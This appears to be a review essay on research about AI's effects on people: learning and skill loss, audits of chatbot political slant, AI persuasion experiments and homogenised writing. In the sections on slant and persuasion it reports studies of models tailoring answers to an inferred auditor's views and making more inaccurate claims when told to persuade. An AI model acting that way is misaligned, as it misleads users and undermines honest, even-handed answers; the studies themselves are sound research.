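In the best-known study in this debate, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write three short essays over several months. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third used no tools. All wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps, which pick up tiny voltage changes at the scalp. The researchers used these recordings to estimate how strongly activity in different parts of the brain was connected.

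The ChatGPT group had the weakest brain connectivity, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. These results come from people who were using AI, so they are weak evidence of how people perform without it. People unsurprisingly find it harder to quote sentences they didn't compose.

The fourth session was the only one in which people who had previously used ChatGPT wrote without it. Eighteen people returned for it and swapped conditions. The former ChatGPT users showed lower brain connectivity in two frequency bands than the researchers had seen in people used to writing alone. The researchers called the harm they attributed to relying on AI "cognitive debt".

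Kovanovic and Marrone (2025), in *ChatGPT and "cognitive debt"*, suggest a simpler explanation: the groups had unequal practice. By the fourth session, the no-tools group had already written three essays unaided, and their brain activity had changed as they became familiar with the task. The former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time. They showed slightly more engagement than the no-tools group had in its first session, as one would expect of beginners. A fair test would have let them write three essays unaided too.

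The sample size is another problem. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also object that Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes without clearly explaining how they allowed for chance findings. Kosmyna and colleagues counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such connections did not necessarily have less brain activity overall. Stanković and colleagues also found that the original paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other on which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

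The term "cognitive debt" implies a deficit that grows with use and persists afterwards, which one final session with 18 people can't establish. Stanković and colleagues add that if debt rose with the amount of work people handed over, the search-engine group should have quoted less accurately than the group without tools, but the two groups did not differ in accuracy.

Weaker connectivity isn't necessarily bad either. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna said that more connectivity can be a sign of deep engagement, but also of inefficient thinking or overload. Kosmyna and Hauptmann ask journalists, in their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025), not to describe their findings with words such as "dumb", "brain rot" and "harm". As evidence about whether AI weakens reasoning, the study deserves much less weight than its fame suggests.

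### Evidence over longer periods

People who worry about declining skills are usually worried about decline over years, and nobody has run a randomised experiment that long. Longer studies generally have to observe people's own choices about using AI.

Gerlich's 2025 survey of 666 people is one of the most cited studies. As *PAUSE* (2026) summarises it, people who used AI tools more showed less critical thinking, and the link was strongest among younger users. Gerlich attributed the link to cognitive offloading, based on a statistical analysis.

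AI use may well weaken critical thinking, but the same correlation would appear if people who dislike effortful thinking used AI more, or if something else, such as education or type of job, affected both AI use and critical thinking. Adding offloading to the analysis does not solve this, because people who think less critically may also offload more. The stronger link among young people could mean that they are more vulnerable, or that they use AI for different things. Measuring the same people several times would at least show which change came first.

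*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) takes a cleverer approach to the same difficulty. It uses millions of interactions with a commercial maths-tutoring system, from before ChatGPT's release to almost three years after it, to compare problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot with problems that are harder to hand over. Study time fell most on the problems that AI could easily do, whereas one would expect a general decline in diligence to reduce it on all kinds of problem. Students also did worse on that material in later supervised tests. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so other explanations remain possible, but this is stronger evidence than a single survey, and it covers a longer period than the experiments.

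Some of the most worrying evidence about people who already have a skill comes from medicine. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced AI, doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The AI analyses images and is not a chatbot, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload. But if AI caused even part of the fall, the doctors lost some of a skill they already had, rather than just missing a chance to learn.

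### Why do some reviews find that students gain?

Several reviews of research in schools and universities reach much more positive conclusions. Many are meta-analyses, which average the effects found in separate studies.

One of the most cited reviews, by Wang and Fan, should no longer count as evidence. It combined 51 studies and reported large gains in learning from ChatGPT and better higher-order thinking, such as analysing and evaluating ideas. Springer Nature withdrew it in April 2026, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. The *Retraction Note* cites discrepancies in the analysis that undermined the editor's confidence in the review's conclusions. The retraction removes evidence that AI helps students, but it doesn't show that AI harms them.

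Other reviews report benefits. *Integrating Generative AI-enhanced Cognitive Systems in Higher Education* (2026) describes a 2025 review in which most studies found significant improvements in academic performance and higher-order thinking. Courses of one to four weeks showed more benefit than longer ones.

These findings conflict less with the experiments than they seem to, because many of the studies measure something else. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) separates exams that students took with AI from exams they took without it. It combines ten studies of programming students, with 1,069 participants in total, and reports Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

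| Exams included | Effect of learning with AI (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |
| Students could use AI in the exam | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| Students could not use AI in the exam | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |

Students who had learned with AI did much better if they still had it in the exam. Without it, they did about as well as students who had learned the ordinary way. Including more AI-assisted exams in a review would therefore raise the average benefit, even if no student had learned more. The same applies to higher-order thinking, because a student can write a better argument with a chatbot's help without reasoning any better.

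The large effect comes from only three studies, so its exact size is uncertain. The result for unaided exams is only partly reassuring, because its interval includes a modest loss as well as a modest gain.

In a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), described in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, about 1,000 secondary-school pupils practised maths with or without GPT-4. Compared with pupils who had no access, those with unrestricted access did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in an exam without AI. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided the loss.

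Unlike in most laboratory tests, a teacher in a course may choose the exercises, check the work and make students explain it. A study of such a course measures the combined effect of the teaching and the AI, so its results may not apply to a pupil who uses a chatbot alone at home. Students may also work harder for a few weeks simply because a tool is new, which could distort the results of short courses. Maier and colleagues found no clear difference between shorter and longer courses, but ten studies are too few to rule one out.

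Not every experiment finds a loss, even without a teacher. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* mentions one by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which AI helped people while they had it and made no detectable difference afterwards. The evidence so far suggests that people often learn less when they let AI do the work, and that the loss is usually modest where researchers have measured it well. Researchers still know little about whether years of use erode skills that adults already have.

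### How to read a new study

Four questions will expose most of the problems described here.

1. **Was AI absent at the test?** If participants still had it, the study measured what they can do with AI. That may be the right measure for a job in which they will always have it, but it isn't evidence about their own reasoning.
2. **Was assignment random?** Look for the exact comparison behind the headline, because a randomised experiment can also contain comparisons between people who chose different ways of using AI. Check too whether the researchers excluded similar shares of each group, and whether there was a group without AI at all.
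3. **How long did it last?** Two periods matter: how long people used the AI, and how long the researchers waited before testing them without it. A test five minutes later may pick up tiredness or annoyance. A test several weeks later says more about skill.
4. **Is the skill one the person still needs?** Few adults suffer from being slow at long division, but a child who can't handle fractions will struggle with algebra. Programmers may not need to write routine code by hand, yet they do have to find faults in it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a small experiment with at most 35 participants, AI sped up the writing of code but slowed people down afterwards when they had to find bugs.

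## Testing AI answers for political slant, and whether slant changes minds

Even people who reason well can reach one-sided conclusions if a chatbot gives them one-sided information. To study this, researchers first audit a chatbot's answers for slant, then test whether slanted answers change what people believe.

### Questionnaires written for people

The simplest way to audit a model is to give it a political questionnaire designed for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements and scores the answers on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). Respondents choose from four options, ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

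AI models usually lean left when tested for political slant. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three questionnaires, and all six leaned left on all three. The longest questionnaire used 1,540 questions that the Pew Research Center had already asked Americans, so the researchers could compare each model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. The models were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of the questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 that divided the parties most.

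These questionnaires can create a political lean that users would rarely see. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) tested ten models on the Political Compass statements without requiring them to pick an option. Four never gave a valid answer, and even the model that complied most often failed to give one about a quarter of the time. Auditors therefore often add an instruction such as "you have to pick one option", which changes how the models respond.

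Suppose a model sets out both sides when asked an open question, but has a 55% chance of choosing the left-wing option on each of 62 statements when forced to choose. An auditor who records only its most likely answer will record the left-wing option all 62 times, making a slight tilt look like a firm ideology.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a practical way to compare millions of answers, and cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way on a range of questionnaires. This consistency makes it unlikely that one questionnaire's wording produced the lean. It does less to rule out forced choice as a cause, because many of these questionnaires use it.

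### Answers that depend on who is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated the questions with one extra sentence, in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and asked for the model's view. On the 500 Pew questions that divided the parties most, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%, depending on the model. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93%.

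The researchers suggest that models already respond to a standard audit as if the person asking wants a left-leaning answer. When they asked the models to describe who was probably asking, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. If they are right, the audits partly measure sycophancy towards the auditor.

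That explanation is plausible, but the data allow others. A model whose answers already match the Democratic position on three-quarters of the questions has more room to move right than left. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the models furthest to the left moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80). But there were only six models, and if they all end up in roughly the same place, those that start further left must move further. The models may also have treated "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to play a conservative Republican. However, the researchers found a weaker version of the same pattern when the asker claimed to work at a conservative or progressive think tank, which sounds less like a request to role-play.

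Whatever the cause, one score from one prompt can't describe what every user sees.

### Paired prompts and the companies' own tests

Most people ask chatbots for explanations or help with writing, so some auditors test how chatbots handle those requests. In a paired-prompt test, they ask a chatbot for the same kind of help for opposing sides, such as one essay defending the Democrats' health policy and another defending the Republicans', and compare the results.

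Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal.

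Anthropic used its own model as the grader, which raises the suspicion that the grader might favour Anthropic's products. The company checked a sample with GPT-5 as the grader, and the two models agreed on 92% of individual pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The largest disagreement was over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and did not do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader defines equal help.

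The models were also tested under different conditions. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's prompt includes instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the results. The score also doesn't show which side a model favours, so a model that always gave conservatives worse help would score the same as one that always gave liberals worse help.

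OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings for each topic, from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. A GPT-5 model graded each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, the older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower. Neutral questions produced little slant, but angry ones produced more, especially angry liberal ones.

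OpenAI also applied the test to real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses about recipes, computer code and holiday plans. If only one response in 100 concerned politics, up to 1% of the political ones could be slanted. The test also left out answers that relied on web search, where the choice of sources could introduce slant.

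Both companies published these results in late 2025 and have since released newer models, so the scores are a poor guide to the chatbots people use today. Testing methods are also changing. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark from November, uses politicians' social media posts to assess models' political stances.

### Asking supporters of both parties

Auditors can also show a chatbot's answers to supporters of both parties and ask which way the answers lean. This measures whether people feel fairly treated, which matters for trust in the product. But people may call an accurate answer biased because they dislike it, and they may not notice that an answer is slanted if they don't know what it leaves out.

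Their ratings also depend on what they have heard about the chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic question with GPT-4.1. When people were told nothing about bias beforehand, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say afterwards that ChatGPT was biased against their party. When the researchers first told people that its training data favoured the other side, more people in both parties said it was biased against them, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. The model and its instructions were the same throughout.

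### "Unbiased" AI in US government contracts

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells federal agencies how to apply it when they buy language models. Their contracts must require "truth-seeking", which means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. They must also require "ideological neutrality", which means that the model does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" and its developers do not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

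The rules cover models that agencies buy, not the chatbots that companies offer to the public, and they exempt national security systems. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo lapses after two years unless the Office extends it. A supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract.

The memo requires suppliers to provide, at a minimum, an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a way to report violations. An agency may also ask for the results of the supplier's own tests, such as paired prompts, but the memo sets no standard test or pass mark. Lawfare criticises the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for not making clear what truthfulness requires.

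Some agencies have added detail. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, introduced a standard contract clause in May. It also calls for testing systems for bias before use and monitoring them afterwards. For now, it leaves out the department's management and operating contracts, citing the difficulty of applying the policy to research.

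### What should neutrality mean when the evidence favours one side?

Truth-seeking and neutrality can conflict, because a truthful answer sometimes favours one party. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment used six popular economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, including the supposed benefits of rent control and the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Democrats are more likely to favour rent control, and Republicans are more likely to believe that tax cuts pay for themselves. A chatbot that reports the economists' view will therefore seem right-wing on rents and left-wing on taxes. An auditor who asked only about taxes would find a left-wing slant in a model that was reporting the consensus.

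An auditor can define neutrality as equal treatment of the two sides. The auditor then doesn't have to decide who is right, but a model can score well by making false claims sound as good as true ones. Paired prompts have this weakness if one side of a pair is factually wrong. An auditor can instead define neutrality as following the evidence. That avoids false balance, but gives a great deal of power to whoever decides which questions the evidence has settled.

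Anthropic and OpenAI try to combine the two. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where more than one legitimate viewpoint exists. People can accept either rule and still disagree about which questions it covers. The executive order is part of that disagreement. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the order lists "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the biases and agendas to keep out of federal AI. Supporters can see this as removing one side's programme from a tool that should be neutral, while opponents can see it as a partisan definition of bias.

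The AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff argues that a left-wing lean is inevitable because right-wing ideologies can conflict with the aim of making models harmless, helpful and honest, according to The Register's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias*. But left and right disagree about what counts as harm, so the lean wouldn't be neutral even if it were inevitable. The high scores of several models in Anthropic's test suggest that developers can at least get a model to help both sides about equally well.

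Separating facts from values would settle part of the dispute. Whether rent control reduces the supply of rented housing is a factual question, so auditors can compare a chatbot's answer with the research. Whether secure tenancies are worth a smaller supply is a question of values, so auditors can check whether the chatbot presents each side fairly. These checks would still miss some slant, because a text can favour one side through its choice of facts even when every sentence is accurate.

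### When researchers tell the AI to persuade

In the largest experiments on changing people's minds, researchers told the AI to argue for one side. The results suggest what a campaign could do with AI, rather than how asking an ordinary chatbot a question affects people's views.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), nearly 77,000 UK adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. They rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the experiment, their agreement ended up 9.4 points closer to the AI's side than that of people who had no such conversation. Among those who had disagreed at the start, the difference was 15.2 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more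 persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added only about 0.4 points. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect more, from 8.3 points to 10.6. Having the AI draft at least 12 replies at each turn, with a second model choosing the one it predicted would persuade best, added 2.3 points for openly available models. This method also made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so persuasive AI does not require an expensive model.

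The most persuasive versions generally made the most factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is only a correlation across versions of the experiment, and replies with more claims may differ in other ways, such as length. The evidence that instructing the AI to use facts affects persuasion is firmer, because the researchers assigned that instruction at random.

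The AI was less accurate when it was more persuasive. Overall, an AI fact-checker, whose ratings largely matched those of professionals, rated 81% of the claims accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, which moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

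The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it became slightly less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. A model pushed to make more factual claims may run out of accurate ones.

Human experts may be no better at this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions.

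Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied the persuasion of voters through conversations with AI in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, although few advertisements hold people's attention that long. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points. Americans may have been harder to persuade because they already knew so much about both candidates.

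Lin and colleagues also found that the AI made more inaccurate claims when it argued for right-wing candidates. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in what models "know" and so spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when the models are told to be truthful.

### From points on a scale to people changing sides

Most people can move 3.9 points and still prefer the same candidate, so a shift of that size does not mean that 3.9% of people changed sides.

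In a hypothetical group of 1,000 likely Trump voters, support is measured on a scale from 0 (certain to support Trump) to 100 (certain to support Harris), and 100 of them start spread evenly between 40 and 50. If everyone moves 3.9 points towards Harris, only those who start above 46.1 cross the midpoint of 50. That is 39 people, or 3.9% of the group. The percentage matches the 3.9-point shift only by coincidence, because it depends on how many people start near the middle, as the table shows. The table's last column assumes that a third of the shift, or 1.3 points, remains after a month.

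| Share of the group starting within 10 points of the midpoint | Change sides at once | Still on the other side after a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 11.7% | 3.9% |

The effect on an election also depends on how many people talk to the chatbot. Suppose half of all voters support Trump, 5% of them talk to the chatbot and 3.9% of those change sides. About one voter in 1,000 would then switch (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.039). Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by about 0.2 percentage points, which would matter only in a very close race.

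This calculation assumes that people vote according to their new preference and that no rival chatbot influences them. It also assumes that everyone's views shift by the same amount, which is unlikely. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, where the AI argued for the economists' view, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who had received no warning. Of those who had held the belief strongly, 34% reversed their view completely. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because the researchers picked people for holding the belief and had no group that skipped the conversation, but some people's views clearly shifted much further than others'.

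### Slant that the user did not ask for

Few people ask a chatbot to change their politics. The more common worry is that its ordinary answers will do so without their noticing, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for deliberate persuasion.

The most direct test comes from *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 1,912 Americans read short, factually accurate summaries of two events: a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 for more teaching about ethnic minorities. Some people read text from Wikipedia. Others read a summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked for an ordinary, liberal or conservative account. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their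 views from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Cohen's d compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The ordinary summaries moved average opinion a tenth of a point to the left, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step. The result was statistically significant for the whole sample, but not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis also found moderate evidence of no effect within the groups. Wikipedia, the source of the comparison text, may have its own slant, which complicates the result.

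Shu and colleagues deliberately chose obscure events. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that familiar events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have shown no effect, because people already have firm opinions about them.

Experiments on writing assistants find larger shifts, but the researchers deliberately slanted the assistants. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes the first, in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose assistant suggested text for one side were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph supporting that side, and were also more likely to say they held that opinion.

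*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A survey after the writing task showed that participants' views had moved towards the assistant's. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* gives the shift as about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is five times the shift from the ordinary history summaries. The shift occurred even in people who did not accept the suggested text. Most people did not notice the slant, and warning participants about possible bias did not meaningfully reduce the shift.

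*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (August 2026) examined how an AI search tool affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, a policy that many people know little about. Under this system, voters rank the candidates, and when a candidate is eliminated, their votes pass to each voter's next choice. The researchers randomly varied whether the tool returned information for or against the system, and whether its tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. The direction of the information strongly affected people's attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect. Both effects were weaker among people who already knew about ranked-choice voting.

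This design compares people who saw favourable information with people who saw unfavourable information, so it can't show how far either group's views moved from what they would have been without AI. Like the writing experiments, it shows what would happen if a company or government deliberately gave a chatbot a strong slant on an unfamiliar subject. It provides much less evidence about the slant chatbots have now.

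### Outside the experiment

Paid participants consider political arguments that they might otherwise ignore. People in Hackenburg and colleagues' study averaged seven exchanges with the AI, though only two were required. But they had signed up for a study, and participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A campaign would have to find people willing to talk to its chatbot.

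Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain to judge descriptions of campaign contacts. They found contact from an AI chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy than contact from a person, although they were not consistently less willing to take part. Distrust of a chatbot weakens its influence but doesn't remove it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strongest warning that ChatGPT was biased against people's own party reduced the change in their beliefs by 28%. These reactions don't protect someone who uses a chatbot to look up a fact and has no reason to expect persuasion.

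Much of the effect fades within a month. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that about a third remained after a similar time. The history and writing studies measured opinions straight after the task. Small shifts might add up over hundreds of conversations, as Karell suggests, or they might level off once people have heard the argument. To find out, researchers would have to assign people to differently slanted chatbots for months.

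Rival election campaigns can use the same tools, and if they reach similar voters with similar skill, much of their influence may cancel out. One-sided experiments can't measure this. A slant shared by the most popular chatbots would not cancel out this way, because it would push most users in the same direction. But if chatbots adapt to their users as strongly as Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest, conservatives and progressives will often get different answers, each closer to what they already believe.

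## Measuring whether AI makes people write and think alike

People who use a chatbot may come to write or think alike even if its answers have no slant. Researchers have looked for this homogenisation in the answers of different models, in texts people write with AI, and in what people write after they stop using it. A finding about one of these doesn't establish anything about the others, and none of them measures opinion directly.

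### Turning likeness into a number

To compare texts, researchers use an embedding model, software that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of lists, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. The average over all pairs measures how alike the texts are as a group.

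Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each write a metaphor about time, and each text gets only two numbers, one for flow and one for loss.

| Writer | Text | Flow | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Time is a river. | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | Time is a tide that carries things away. | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Cara, alone | Time is a thief. | 0 | 1 |
| Cara, with a chatbot | Time is a river that steals our days. | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The squares of the numbers in each row add up to 1, so the similarity between two texts is the product of their flow numbers plus the product of their loss numbers. Ann and Ben score 0.8 (1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6). When Cara writes alone, she scores 0.6 with Ben and 0 with Ann, so the average of the three pairs is 0.47. If she accepts the chatbot's line, she scores 0.96 with Ben and 0.6 with Ann, and the average rises to 0.79. Only her text has changed, and a judge might well prefer the new version. Some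 researchers report distance instead, which is 1 minus similarity. In this example, the average distance falls from 0.53 to 0.21.

Real embeddings have no such neat labels. Their scores mix ideas with topic, wording, format and length, and scores from different embedding models are not comparable. Researchers interested in style may therefore measure something narrower, such as how much the texts vary in complexity.

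Comparing people in pairs will also make a result look more certain than it is if the test treats the pairs as independent. Thirty people make 435 pairs, but each person appears in 29 of them.

### Do different chatbots give the same answers?

If each chatbot were repetitive in its own way, a population could keep its variety by using several of them. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested this by giving three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The tasks were to think of unusual uses for an object such as a fork, to produce a chain of words each prompted by the one before, and to list ten words as unrelated as possible. For the main comparison, the researchers kept seven models, each from a different developer, because models from the same company might resemble each other for that reason alone.

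| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, but they were much more similar to each other. The statistical tests counted pairs as separate observations, so the tiny p-values mean little, but the gaps are very large. When Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word answers, the gap narrowed but remained (0.708 for models and 0.850 for people), so phrasing alone didn't explain it. Answers that other researchers had collected in person, before chatbots were common, varied about as much as those of the 102 people. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as novel and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score, the distance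 on the first test rose to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

Those models are now old. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) looked for a trend in 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. It compared only models that different developers had released at around the same time. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On 100 requests based on what real users had asked, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

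If newer models write longer lists of uses, that could explain part of the larger fall. Patel and colleagues turned each model's whole list into a single embedding and did not control for length. In Wenger and Kenett's study, a version of the instructions that produced wordier answers also produced more similar ones (0.427 instead of 0.459, where lower means more similar).

The 100 requests come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of this subject, which put them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models wrote the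 same motto for a self-help page, though both were from the Qwen family.

To interpret a similarity of 0.8, we need to know how varied answers to the same request would score. Jiang and colleagues used a reference of 0.1 to 0.2, the similarity of answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that answers on the same topic will score higher than that. They took pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction, but much less than the original comparison suggested. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts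 that unrelated requests are not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues nevertheless found striking repetition themselves. When they asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. In the answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 other models, the figure was 90.2%. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer's team tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might often give the same answer too. Nobody knows how often, because neither team has answers from people to compare. Schaeffer's team tried to collect some online but gave up because they suspected that most of the submissions had come from AI.

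There is good evidence that models resemble each other more than people do on short creativity tests. The same is probably true for ordinary requests, but nobody has measured the difference properly.

### Texts that people write with AI

People choose, edit and reject what a chatbot offers, so using similar models does not necessarily make them write or think alike. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the experiment that started this line of research. As Doshi, Hauser and their colleagues recount in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, participants wrote eight-sentence stories, and some could first see up to five short story ideas from an AI. Judges rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and better written, but those stories were also more alike.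 The same researchers later found this pattern in other tasks, including humorous caption contests. A systematic review by Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer, described in Tilburg University's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026), also concludes that creative work tends to become more uniform across a group when people use AI.

In experiments like the first one, everyone used the same model for the same task. Outside the laboratory, people have different tasks, word their requests differently and bring their own material, which should weaken the effect.

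*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of real writing, covering more than 880,000 texts. Nature Human Behaviour published it in August 2026. In one part, the researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, and had three older models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro) rephrase them or correct their grammar. They then compared how much the writing varied in complexity before and after.

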